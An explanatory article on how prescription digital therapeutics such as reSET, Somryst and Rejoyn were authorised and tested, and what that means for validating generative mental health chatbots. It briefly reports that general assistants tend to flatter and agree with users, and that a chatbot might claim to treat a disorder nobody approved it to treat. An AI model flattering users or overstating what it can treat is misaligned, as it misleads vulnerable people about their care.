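# What prescription digital therapeutics teach about validating conversational AI for mental health

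## Prescription digital therapeutics and clinical chatbots

Prescription digital therapeutics are software treatments, usually smartphone apps, that a regulator has authorised as medical devices and that patients can get only through a clinician. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised reSET, an app for substance use disorders and the first of these treatments with a claim to treat a disease. Lakhan (2025), in *Decoding FDA Labeling of Prescription Digital Therapeutics*, counted thirteen by May 2025, about half of them for psychiatric conditions or insomnia. Most deliver some form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured psychological treatment in which patients learn to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep their symptoms going.

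Chatbots that run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text, have spread much faster than prescription digital therapeutics. They now answer questions about grief, panic and medication at any hour. Nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 used one for mental health advice in 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The FDA has authorised none of them for that purpose. Prescription digital therapeutics are the nearest precedent for proving that such a chatbot works as a treatment.

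### Telling the products apart

A digital therapeutic and a wellness app can look identical and differ mostly in intended use, meaning what the maker claims the product is for. A company may sell breathing exercises for everyday stress without seeking FDA authorization. If it offers the same exercises as a treatment for an anxiety disorder, it is selling a medical device. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker on an app maker's website, reads the FDA's January 2026 wellness guidance as making the same distinction.

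The prescription is a further condition, and some authorised health software does without it. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, cite Natural Cycles, a menstrual tracking app that the FDA authorised for sale without one. The agency tends to require a prescription where the disease is serious, where a trained clinician has to make the diagnosis, or where somebody needs to follow the patient up. (Most of that paper's authors worked for Pear Therapeutics, the maker of reSET.)

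Parks (2025) explains in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* that rule-based chatbots use explicit rules to select prewritten replies. Generative chatbots compose new replies, guided by their developers' written instructions. If a user types that she has slept badly since her father died, a rule-based chatbot might match the word "slept" and send its standard message on sleep, while a generative one might write about her father. Parks describes generative chatbots as more flexible but less predictable.

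Some companies build generative chatbots specifically for mental health. Limbic, for example, has an AI voice agent that delivers CBT over the telephone. Others, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, offer general assistants that people also use for support. Both kinds may run on the same foundation model, the underlying general-purpose language model, since many developers build on another company's model. Specialist developers add instructions, clinical material and some limits on what the chatbot will discuss. General assistants also tend to flatter users and agree with them, which a therapist would often have to avoid.

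These boundaries are easy to blur in practice. On Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas, Parks found a character that presented itself as a licensed counsellor practising since 1999, with a small notice below to treat everything as fiction. Many specialist companies are more careful and offer "support" without claiming to treat anything, which keeps their chatbots outside device regulation. Parks and her co-authors, who all worked for one such company when they wrote, nevertheless argue that these companies owe users systematic evidence of safety.

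### Six weeks with Rejoyn

Rejoyn, from the drug company Otsuka, is a fairly typical prescription product. It is for adults aged 22 and over with major depressive disorder who already take an antidepressant and remain under a clinician's care. Otsuka's summary, which the FDA (2024) published with its clearance letter, describes the course in some detail.

Patients use the Rejoyn app three times a week, and each session pairs a memory exercise with a short lesson. In the exercise, the patient views a series of faces expressing emotions and has to recall the sequence. According to Otsuka's *Rejoyn Digital Brochure*, the exercise takes 20 to 30 minutes, and its difficulty adjusts to the patient's performance. The theory is that depression weakens working memory for emotional material and that training it may help people control their emotions. The lesson is a three- to four-minute CBT animation,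 followed by an activity away from the phone or a guided audio exercise. Text messages between sessions repeat points from the lessons and encourage the patient to return.

Rejoyn gives patients 18 exercises and 18 lessons over six weeks. For the final four weeks of the course, the exercises are unavailable, but patients can still refer to the lessons and continue to receive messages. The prescriber sees none of this because Rejoyn has no clinician portal. It also does not monitor symptoms and cannot send alerts.

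Other products differ in length and content. Patients on reSET work through up to 62 lessons in twelve weeks, and their clinicians do get a portal. Motivista, an app for schizophrenia, runs for sixteen weeks, with three of orientation, twelve of working towards personal goals and one of consolidation. Such software can adjust to the patient, but only within limits its designers set. Rejoyn's exercise adjusts, for example, but every patient gets the same lessons.

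### How a trial measures improvement

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck and a later difference between them points to the treatment. In Mirai, the Rejoyn trial, researchers randomly assigned 194 people to Rejoyn and 192 to a sham app, which resembled the treatment but lacked its supposed active ingredient. Sham users memorised shapes instead of faces, for about the same time, and had no CBT lessons. The trial's protocol, *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)*, explains that people may report feeling better merely because they are using a therapeutic app in a study. If both groups have an app, that effect should largely cancel out.

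"Feeling better" has to become a number, and three symptom scales recur throughout this field. Higher scores are worse on all of them.

- **PHQ-9** (Patient Health Questionnaire): patients rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Mirai's participants began at about 15.
- **GAD-7** (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale): patients rate seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way, for a total between 0 and 21. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety.
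- **MADRS** (Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale): a clinician interviews the patient about the past week and rates ten items from 0 to 6, for a total between 0 and 60. Mirai's participants began at about 28.

The first two are quick and cheap, and an app can administer them. MADRS requires a trained interviewer, who need not know which app the patient had. The Mirai trial used interviewers who did not know, and its primary endpoint, the one result chosen in advance to judge the trial, was MADRS.

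After six weeks, the Rejoyn group's MADRS score had fallen by 9.03 points and the sham group's by 7.25, a difference of 1.78. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if Rejoyn worked no better than the sham, was 0.0568. The trial therefore narrowly missed the researchers' preset threshold of 0.049. This analysis left out 32 people who had never completed a session or had no later MADRS score. An intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, gave a difference of 2.12 and a p-value of 0.0211. The PHQ-9 results also favoured Rejoyn, but the difference on the GAD-7 was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The FDA cleared the app, though several specialists told Psychiatric News they had doubts about how well it works.

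Researchers often measure the size of a benefit, which a p-value does not give, with an effect size. This is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* (Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate an effect size for Rejoyn. Scores fell by an average of 9.07 points with Rejoyn and 7.53 with the sham, a difference of 1.55 when calculated from the unrounded averages. The standard deviation of those changes, pooled across the two groups, was about 8.7.

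effect size = 1.55 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.18

So the benefit beyond the sham falls just short of "small". If the results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Rejoyn user would have improved more than a randomly chosen sham user about 55 times in 100.

The effect size depends partly on the divisor. Patients' scores varied less at the start of the trial, and dividing by their standard deviation at that point, 6.0, gives 0.26. The choice of comparison matters far more. Measured only against their own starting point, Rejoyn users improved by 1.5 standard deviations, but the people memorising shapes improved by nearly 1.3. A company that reported only how its own users changed over six weeks would therefore be reporting mostly what would have happened anyway. Pilot results need similar caution. *A randomized, controlled pilot trial of the Emotional Faces Memory Task*, which tested the face exercise alone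 in 51 people, found an effect size of 0.46, but it used a different depression scale and a different control.

An average also may not show who benefits. Hudgens and colleagues, whose team included employees of Otsuka and Click Therapeutics, estimated that a patient's MADRS score has to fall by 8 to 10 points for the patient to find the change meaningful. About 50% of Rejoyn users and 45% of sham users had a drop of at least 8 points, while 45% and 35% had a drop of at least 10. These thresholds describe change within one person, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.78-point difference between groups. The team also derived the thresholds after the trial, from the same data it applied them to, and advises caution.

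### From reSET to Motivista

Lakhan's thirteen products, with Motivista added, make the following timeline. It may omit others that the FDA authorised after May 2025.

| Year | Product and maker | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | reSET (Pear Therapeutics) | Substance use disorder |
| 2018 | reSET-O (Pear Therapeutics) | Opioid use disorder |
| 2020 | Somryst (Pear Therapeutics) | Chronic insomnia |
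| 2020 | EndeavorRx (Akili) | Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children |
| 2021 | Parallel (Mahana) and Regulora (metaMe Health) | Irritable bowel syndrome |
| 2023 | AspyreRx (Better Therapeutics) | Type 2 diabetes |
| 2023 | Stanza (Swing Therapeutics) | Fibromyalgia |
| 2024 | Rejoyn (Otsuka) | Major depressive disorder |
| 2024 | MamaLift Plus (Curio) | Postpartum depression |
| 2024 | SleepioRx (Big Health) | Chronic insomnia |
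| 2024 | DaylightRx (Big Health) | Generalised anxiety disorder |
| 2025 | CT-132 (Click Therapeutics) | Episodic migraine |
| 2026 | Motivista, or CT-155 (Click Therapeutics) | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia |

The right-hand column overstates what some of these products were authorised to do. The FDA authorised reSET-O only to keep patients with opioid use disorder in outpatient treatment. It authorised EndeavorRx, a game, only to improve attention as measured by a computer test, and the EndeavorRx label warns that hyperactivity may not improve. Most of the others are add-ons to ordinary care. A place on the list also doesn't mean that a product lasted. Pear, which had three of the first four products, went bankrupt in 2023.

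Motivista, the most recent and in some ways the most ambitious of these products, targets the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, which are losses of motivation, pleasure and expression. The FDA (2026) cleared the app on 30 July 2026 for adults whose hallucinations and delusions are stable and who stay in clinician-managed care. Click had randomised 457 people to Motivista or to a control app with a similar daily routine. After sixteen weeks, scores on an interview about motivation and pleasure had fallen by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0003) on the endpoint that Click had chosen in advance.

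### Generative chatbots and the question of proof

No chatbot appears in the table. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 states that the FDA had not granted marketing authorisation to any chatbot for mental health care. That includes rule-based chatbots. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, but that none, in any field of medicine, used generative AI.

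Two companies advertise that their mental health chatbots have an FDA designation for faster review, but GAO points out that this does not guarantee the outcome. Limbic's voice agent has a place in a federal pilot that lets companies collect patient data before authorisation. There are no rules specific to these products yet. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all types of medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the discussion paper and stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. The FDA's list of documents "under construction" includes guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

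The existing rule for psychiatric apps requires that clinical data "validate the model of behavioral therapy as implemented by the device", which a chatbot maker will find hard to do. The requirement was manageable for Rejoyn because patients with a prescription will see the same 18 lessons that were tested in the trial. A generative chatbot writes its side of the therapy afresh in each conversation, so a patient who starts using it after the trial will read replies that no trial participant read, possibly from a foundation model that its supplier has since changed. Randomisation and the symptom scales work the same way whatever the treatment is, but it is less clear what a good trial result would establish about the next patient's conversations, what a fair sham for a conversation would be, or how anyone could check in advance for a rare and dangerous reply. It is therefore an open question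 which parts of the earlier products' proof carry over to software that composes its own replies, and which parts depended on the content staying fixed.

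## What FDA authorisation establishes

FDA authorisation means that a company may legally sell its app for a stated use. It does not by itself establish that the app works or that the version on a patient's phone is the one researchers tested, though patients may reasonably assume both.

The FDA authorised reSET as a mobile app, for example, but the 255 people assigned to reSET in the main trial used a desktop version, most of them mainly at their clinic. According to the FDA's decision summary, available from the medical device consultancy Innolitics, the agency accepted this evidence because a side-by-side comparison had found the content equivalent. Reviewers reasonably concluded that the app was "likely to provide similar benefit". However, the trial also let reSET users win prizes, typically worth about a dollar, for finishing lessons and passing drug tests. The comparison group could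 not win prizes, and the FDA acknowledged that nobody had evaluated reSET without the incentives. A patient whose clinic offers only the app's virtual rewards is using reSET in a form that the trial did not test.

### Three routes to the market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A maker's route to the market depends mainly on the class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

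Premarket approval is for high-risk (class III) devices. The maker has to supply valid proof from clinical investigations that the device is safe and effective. None of the thirteen prescription digital therapeutics that Lakhan counted took this route.

De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, an earlier device to which the maker can claim equivalence. The maker submits clinical data, and the FDA weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and writes special controls, requirements that every later device of that type must also meet. The new device can then serve as a predicate. Five of the thirteen, including reSET, took this route.

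The other eight went through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Review can be quick when the new device closely resembles its predicate. Lakhan found that the FDA cleared Parallel, an app for irritable bowel syndrome, in 29 days, because its predicate was an earlier web version of the same product. The median for all thirteen products was 271 days.

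Psychiatric apps need clinical data for 510(k) clearance because their special controls require it. Watson and colleagues describe 510(k) clearance in general as requiring such data, but Amyx, Alebouyeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization* that many other devices are cleared with no clinical evidence. The FDA "clears" devices through 510(k) and "approves" only those that go through premarket approval, so an advertisement for an "FDA-approved" therapy app probably uses the wrong word.

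### The rule for psychiatric apps

The De Novo decision on reSET created a device type called the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders", which includes seven of Lakhan's thirteen products. The rule for this type, 21 CFR 882.5801 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*), covers only prescription software that provides behavioural therapy for a specific condition alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment.

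The special controls require clinical data that describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder and validate the therapy as the app delivers it. The maker must describe the software in detail, test it, analyse its hazards and document that it carries out the therapy effectively. Labels must explain how to use the app, list the phones it runs on and summarise the clinical testing for doctors. They must also warn that the app is not a standalone therapy and does not replace medication.

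The rule doesn't mention a randomised trial, a control group or a minimum benefit. FDA staff advise companies on some of these points. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a presentation by one of the agency's assistant directors, lists a randomised trial with a reasonable control arm, good blinding, suitable outcome measures and a long enough duration. These are only considerations, and the agency can be flexible about results, as it was when Rejoyn's trial narrowly missed its primary endpoint.

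Scott also lists the three hazards that the special controls are meant to reduce: the treatment doesn't work and the patient's condition worsens, the software fails and delays access, or somebody uses it incorrectly. That list is fairly complete for a course of fixed lessons. Reviewers can read every sentence a patient will see, so they don't need a separate control for bad advice.

### From addiction to insomnia

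Somryst was the first product cleared under this rule for a kind of disorder quite different from its predicate's. It is a nine-week CBT course for insomnia, with six units of lessons and a sleep diary, while its predicate was Pear's own addiction program, reSET. FDA records show that Pear applied in June 2019 and received clearance on 23 March 2020.

Insomnia and addiction are different illnesses, so the application relied on the distinction between intended use and a narrower legal term, indications for use, which means the particular condition and patients. In its summary of the application, in Innolitics' *K191716*, Pear argued that the two products differed only in their indications and had the same intended use because both were computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. Pear then compared the technology feature by feature. Both products were phone apps that delivered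 CBT through text, video and audio, with a dashboard for the clinician. reSET had quizzes and reports of cravings instead of Somryst's sleep diary. Pear called these differences minor, and the FDA agreed that the two products were substantially equivalent.

The evidence that Somryst helps people sleep came instead from two randomised trials of its own, as the special controls required. The trials had 1,149 and 303 participants, and both tested SHUTi, a browser program that Pear described as equivalent to Somryst. After nine weeks in the larger trial, scores on a 28-point insomnia scale had fallen by 8.6 points with SHUTi and by 2.9 with a general health website. The difference is large, but the analysis covered only the 250 of 574 SHUTi users and 342 of 575 controls who still supplied data. A larger share of participants stayed in the smaller trial, which found a similar advantage.

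Somryst therefore had good evidence of benefit, but none of it came from the comparison with reSET, which placed Somryst in a legal category. The trials showed that an earlier version of the program worked, and applying that result to the app depended on the two having the same content. Amyx and colleagues treat the smaller trial as pivotal and date it to eight and a half years before clearance.

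Authorisation can also continue without a new review of the evidence. In September 2023, the year Pear went bankrupt, the FDA wrote to the company that it had moved Somryst to a new product code and had not reviewed the submission again.

Somryst then became a predicate for other products. Big Health cited it for SleepioRx, another insomnia program, and for DaylightRx, which treats generalised anxiety disorder. Curio cited it for MamaLift Plus, which treats postpartum depression. The chain of predicates from DaylightRx runs through an insomnia app to an addiction app, and no trial in that chain compared one product with another. This is consistent with the FDA's use of "substantially equivalent", which doesn't mean equally beneficial but is easily misread that way.

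### A chatbot with a scripted predicate

If a company built a generative chatbot to deliver CBT for insomnia and named Somryst as its predicate, it could reuse Pear's argument on intended use almost unchanged. It would have to sell the chatbot on prescription, for insomnia only, and as an addition to a clinician's care. A chatbot for anyone who wants to talk at night would fail on intended use, because the rule does not cover standalone or general-purpose therapy.

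The technology makes the argument difficult. Pear's comparison listed the content of both its products as text, video and audio, and a chatbot, which also produces text, would look much like Somryst at that level of description. But the legal test is whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and composing replies on the spot surely does. Scott's example hazards for generative products include failing to recognise a suicidal crisis, mistaking the symptoms of a physical illness for a mental one, and giving invented or incorrect therapeutic advice. For the last two, the risk-control column of Scott's table contains only a question mark. None of these examples is among the three hazards behind the existing rule.

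Rejoyn also cites reSET as its predicate, although Rejoyn's main exercise is remembering faces and nothing in reSET resembles it. The company might argue that if lessons on refusing drugs can be the predicate for a memory task, lessons about sleep can be the predicate for a conversation about sleep. Rejoyn's case does show how loosely the FDA has read "equivalent", but it offers weaker support on safety, because Rejoyn's designers had settled what it could show a patient before the trial began, and the FDA could inspect all of it.

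De Novo looks like the better fit for a first generative chatbot, since it lets the FDA write controls for the product's specific hazards. The FDA did this for EndeavorRx, the attention game for children. The resulting rule covers seizures, screen addiction, frustration and poor sleep, none of which appear in the rule for psychiatric apps.

The special controls for a first chatbot would also matter for later ones, which could cite it as a predicate. Two such chatbots might have the same intended use and similar screens but run on different foundation models, and so answer the same patient differently. A single chatbot may also stop being equivalent to its earlier version as its foundation model changes. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers, FDA notes that foundation models may not be medical devices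 themselves and that their makers intend them to change rapidly. Chatbot makers could not use the argument that supported Somryst's move from browser to phone, which was that the content was the same.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by keeping the chatbot close to a script. The language model could, for example, choose among approved passages and write only the sentences that connect them. Lakhan, who works for Click Therapeutics, worries that relying on predicates pushes companies towards familiar designs instead of new ones. Some of that pressure may be good for a treatment that talks to people with psychiatric disorders, since a narrower chatbot would at least give reviewers more to inspect.

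### The published evidence behind 45 products

The amount of evidence behind authorised products can differ from what the rules require. Amyx and colleagues searched FDA databases for digital therapeutics with a decision between 2019 and 2022 and found 45. They then searched a trial registry, the medical literature, company websites and FDA documents for every study of each product, and found 436 studies, with a median of seven per product and a range from none to 73. They counted a study as pivotal if it was a randomised trial in the patients and condition for which the FDA first authorised the product.

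| Publicly available evidence | Products | Share of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A pivotal trial, before or after authorisation | 21 | 46.7% |
| Pivotal trial results available at first authorisation | 9 | 20.0% |
| No results from any study before first authorisation | 24 | 53.3% |
| No sign of any study before first authorisation | 13 | 28.9% |
| No studies at all | 5 | 11.1% |

At the other extreme, 14 products, including Somryst, had studies of every type the team looked for, from early pilots to research on ordinary use after release. Somryst's earliest pilot, with 44 people, began more than 13 years before clearance, and a later study followed 7,216 people using it in everyday life.

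Of the products first authorised through 510(k), 65.6% had no pivotal trial, compared with 23.1% of those that went through De Novo or premarket approval. This is consistent with companies running expensive trials mainly when they have to.

These figures are less informative about therapy apps than they seem. Of the 45 products, 32 combined software with hardware, and only eight were software alone. The largest group was for muscle and joint conditions, followed by diabetes and women's health. Two were for sleep disorders, two were for giving up smoking, and none was for depression or an anxiety disorder. Only about three of the 13 products without built-in hardware lacked a pivotal trial, compared with 21 of the 32 that combined hardware and software. The 46.7% figure therefore understates the proportion of prescription therapy apps with a pivotal trial.

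FDA reviewers may also have seen results that the public has not. Amyx and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20% to 51% of the studies mentioned in FDA documents had never been published. The special controls for psychiatric apps mean that some clinical data must have existed, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe one cannot weigh unpublished results. Amyx and colleagues also counted studies without grading their quality, and even pivotal trials can be poor.

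After their first authorisation, 26 of the 45 products in the study received at least one further clearance for a modified version, typically within two years. One product had eleven authorisations in all. A trial run before the first of these may have tested a rather different product from the one now on sale.

### One chatbot, two labels

Most mental health apps never go through the FDA's authorisation process. According to the FDA's briefing, tens of thousands are on the market, while fewer than twenty digital mental health devices have been authorised.

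The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a device, as long as the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, explains how the agency applies this exemption. A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it carries a low risk. Claims to promote relaxation or build self-esteem count as wellness claims, as do claims about stress.

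Some products fall between wellness claims and treatment claims because they mention a disease but promise only to support a healthy lifestyle. One of the FDA's examples is an app that records sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, places such software under enforcement discretion, meaning that it may legally be a device but the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements against it.

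Suppose a company plans to sell one generative chatbot under two names, with the same model, instructions and replies. It markets "Evening" for unwinding and managing stress, and "Evening Rx" for treating generalised anxiety disorder. Evening Rx is a medical device, so the company needs clinical data and FDA authorisation before it can sell it. The company makes only a wellness claim for Evening, so if the product is also low-risk, it can be released without evidence that it works. A woman with an undiagnosed anxiety disorder could describe her panic attacks to Evening and receive the same reply that Evening Rx would have given her.

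It is less clear whether Evening is low-risk. The FDA asks whether the product is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether its technology could endanger people without specific controls. The agency's examples are physical, such as lasers, sunlamps and electrical nerve stimulation. But a mental health product can do harm without being invasive. Amyx and colleagues cite an online training for people with suicidal thoughts that increased self-harm. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type. It regulates software that delivers CBT for psychiatric disorders, so a "stress" chatbot that guides users through a course of CBT might not qualify as low-risk. The company could answer that the regulated type covers only treatments for disorders, and that Evening doesn't claim to treat one.

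The FDA expects everything a wellness product tells its users, including the claims they see on screen, to stay within the stated intended use. The maker of a scripted app can check this by reading the script, but a chatbot like Evening might tell a user that it can treat her panic disorder even though nobody at the company wrote or approved that sentence. It is unclear whether the FDA would count this as a claim by the company. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 guidance does not specifically address AI products and that questions remain about generative ones.

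A user therefore cannot tell from the wellness label whether a chatbot works. The FDA says in the guidance that falling under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

The FDA has sometimes relaxed its requirements even for products that claim to treat a disorder. In April 2020, it announced that companies could sell certain low-risk apps for psychiatric conditions during the COVID-19 emergency without first seeking 510(k) clearance. That policy ended in November 2023. While it was in effect, patients used some apps that were legally sold as treatments but that the FDA had never assessed.

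### State laws on AI therapy

States regulate who may practise as a therapist, and in 2025 several of them extended these rules to software. Illinois adopted the strictest rules. Since August 2025, nobody there may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' data.

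A product's label can also affect whether it is legal under these laws. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so Evening might be lawful there while the ban on therapeutic conversation might apply to Evening Rx, which has much better evidence. A company that won FDA authorisation for a generative chatbot would still have to check in each state whether patients could legally talk to it.

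## Efficacy and the choice of comparison in trials of prescription apps

Efficacy is how much better patients do with a treatment than similar patients do with a stated alternative in a controlled trial. The same app can therefore have high efficacy compared with a waiting list and almost none compared with a convincing sham.

Some people who sleep better after nine weeks with an insomnia app would have recovered anyway. Others joined the trial in an unusually bad month and would probably have scored better at the next measurement whatever they did, an effect known as regression to the mean. Some were also taking sleeping pills, liked the researchers' phone calls or expected the app to help. Comparing the app group with a control group removes the effects of whatever the two groups have in common. The effects of any other differences between them remain in the result, whether or not they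 have anything to do with the therapy.

### What each control leaves unexplained

In a trial with a waitlist control, the comparison group gets the treatment only after the trial ends. Comparing the two groups controls for natural recovery and regression to the mean, but not for expectation, because one group has something new to try while the other knows it has to wait. People on a waitlist may also put off looking for other help, which would make the app seem better than it is.

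Usual care is whatever treatment patients would ordinarily receive. It is a suitable comparison for an app meant to supplement that treatment, since doctors want to know what the app adds. But the app group also gets novelty and extra attention, and a trial against usual care cannot separate their effects from those of the app's lessons. Usual care also varies, so the same app may add less at a good clinic than at a poor one.

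An education control gives the comparison group reading material, such as web pages on the causes of insomnia. If the app does better, information alone is unlikely to be the reason. But reading a few pages takes much less time than a nine-week course, and participants may realise they got the lesser option.

A sham app comes closest to matching the experience of treatment, but a trial that uses one measures only the effect of what the designers left out of the sham. If the sham is unconvincing, participants' expectations again affect the result. If it has some therapeutic effect of its own, the trial underestimates the app's effect.

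Researchers can also compare an app with a rival treatment, such as a therapist or a drug. This is the most useful comparison for a patient choosing between the two, but a finding of no difference could mean that both work or that neither does. It also takes a lot of participants, because two real treatments usually differ less than a treatment and a waiting list. A common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, is:

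people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

A trial needs about 64 people per group to detect an effect size of 0.5, and about 1,600 per group to detect one of 0.1. Amyx and colleagues found that the pivotal trials of authorised digital therapeutics had a median of 188 participants in total. Patel and Butte (2020), in *Characteristics and challenges of the clinical pipeline of digital therapeutics*, noted that nobody had yet explored how such products would be compared with conventional treatments. None of the six trials below compared an app directly with a rival treatment.

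### Six pivotal trials

The figures for reSET, reSET-O and Somryst and the p-values for Rejoyn come from FDA decision summaries on Innolitics. The figures for EndeavorRx come from the 2020 trial report in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and those for Motivista (CT-155) come from the FDA's clearance documents. In the last column, the app group's result comes first.

| Product | Participants | Comparison | Length | Primary endpoint | Result |
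|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reSET | 507 | Usual care, no prizes | 12 weeks | Abstinence in weeks 9–12; staying in treatment | Abstinent: 29.7% and 16.0% (p = 0.0076). Dropped out: 27.8% and 36.5% (p = 0.0316) |
| reSET-O | 170 | Usual care with medication and rewards | 12 weeks | Longest abstinence from opioids and cocaine | No established benefit. Dropped out: 17.6% and 31.6% (p = 0.0224) |
| Somryst | 303 | Online education about insomnia | 9 weeks | Insomnia severity; time to fall asleep; time awake at night | Severity fell by 7.8 and 2.9 points (p < 0.0001) |
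| EndeavorRx | 348 | Word game | 4 weeks | Computer test of attention | Score rose by 0.93 and 0.03 (p = 0.006) |
| Rejoyn | 386 | Sham app | 6 weeks | MADRS depression score | Fell by 9.03 and 7.25 points (p = 0.0568) |
| Motivista | 457 | Control app with a similar routine | 16 weeks | Interview about motivation and pleasure | Fell by 6.8 and 4.2 points (p = 0.0003) |

Somryst has the most convincing result of the six. People who used it, after sleeping badly for at least six months, fell asleep about 21 minutes sooner than before, compared with 9 minutes in the education group. The confidence interval for insomnia severity implies an effect size of about 1, compared with 0.18 for Rejoyn. Part of that gap may reflect Somryst's easier comparison, since fixed web pages couldn't pass for a six-part course and participants scored their own sleep. But CBT may also do more for insomnia than memory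 training does for depression, and we can't tell from these trials how much each explanation contributes.

Comparing the two Somryst trials gives a rough check on the education control. In the 303-person trial, the controls read about insomnia, and their scores fell by 2.9 points. In the larger trial, the controls used a website about nutrition, exercise and other general health topics, with nothing about sleep, and their scores fell by almost the same amount. The trials involved different people in different countries, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that information about sleep did little by itself.

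The education group in the smaller trial also kept improving after the nine weeks. According to the summary on Innolitics, its score had fallen by 6.0 points after a year, compared with 9.6 for the program's users. The difference between the groups had shrunk from 4.9 points to 3.5.

### Expectation and blinding

The improvement that comes merely from expecting an app to help, which researchers sometimes call a digital placebo effect, is hard to separate from other causes of improvement. Rejoyn's sham users, for example, improved by more than 7 points on MADRS, but they also all took an antidepressant throughout the trial. They had to be fairly depressed to enter, so some regression to the mean is likely. Otsuka's summary for the FDA also describes weekly contact with trial staff, by video call in weeks 2, 4 and 6 and by telephone in weeks 1, 3 and 5, plus reminders for anyone who missed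 a session. For a depressed person living alone, those calls may have helped more than the sham app did.

To measure the app placebo effect, researchers would need a third group that got the medication and the calls but no app. None of the six trials had one, so it is wrong to call the whole 7 points a placebo response, though people often describe improvement in sham groups that way.

Expectation would distort a comparison less if participants didn't know which treatment they had. This is easier to arrange with a drug, because capsules look the same whatever they contain, while an app's users see everything it does. Otsuka and Click instead tried to hide the purpose of the two apps. In the Psychiatrist.com interview *Inside Rejoyn a Breakthrough for Major Depression*, Otsuka's Daniel Carpenter says staff told participants they would receive one of two digital therapeutics for depression.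 So sham users had no obvious reason to think theirs was the fake.

This was a sensible approach, but it depended on people not telling each other about their apps. The trial's protocol, *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)*, acknowledges that participants may spontaneously tell an interviewer about their exercises. An interviewer who hears about sad and angry faces can work out which app the participant is using.

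Researchers can check for this by asking participants which treatment they think they had. In its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for Proliv Rx, a brain-stimulation device for treating depression at home, the FDA described a moderate level of uncertainty about the benefit, partly because the researchers had checked the blinding only at the start. But answers collected at the end are also hard to interpret, because patients who have recovered tend to guess that they had the real treatment. A correct guess may therefore be a result of the benefit rather than a cause of it.

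Mirai's results are consistent with some loss of blinding. The difference between groups was not statistically significant on the MADRS, which independent interviewers scored. It was clearer on the PHQ-9, which patients filled in themselves (1.58 points, p = 0.003), and on a seven-point severity rating by clinicians at the trial sites (0.26 points, p = 0.0098). But the groups hardly differed on the GAD-7, an anxiety scale that patients also filled in themselves. If Rejoyn users had rated themselves generously because they knew which app they had, their anxiety scores would probably have benefited too.

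Carpenter makes a different argument, that the sham's task of memorising shapes has a "cognitive effect" of its own. Hudgens and colleagues similarly point out that an app may show a smaller effect against a sham than against a waitlist, because sham users also expect to benefit. Both points are fair, and a patient who feels better won't care whether expectation was the cause. But if a cheap puzzle app can provide most of the improvement, there is less reason to prescribe an expensive app.

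The comparison with the sham also doesn't show which part of Rejoyn works. Sham users had no CBT lessons, so the 1.78-point difference could come from the faces, the lessons or the additional time.

### Prizes and therapy hours in the reSET trial

The reSET trial had no sham control, and its two groups differed in several ways. Patients in usual care had about four to six hours of group or individual therapy a week. Patients in the reSET group replaced two of those hours with at least four computer lessons a week. Only the reSET group could win prizes, a few worth as much as $100, for completing lessons and testing negative for drugs.

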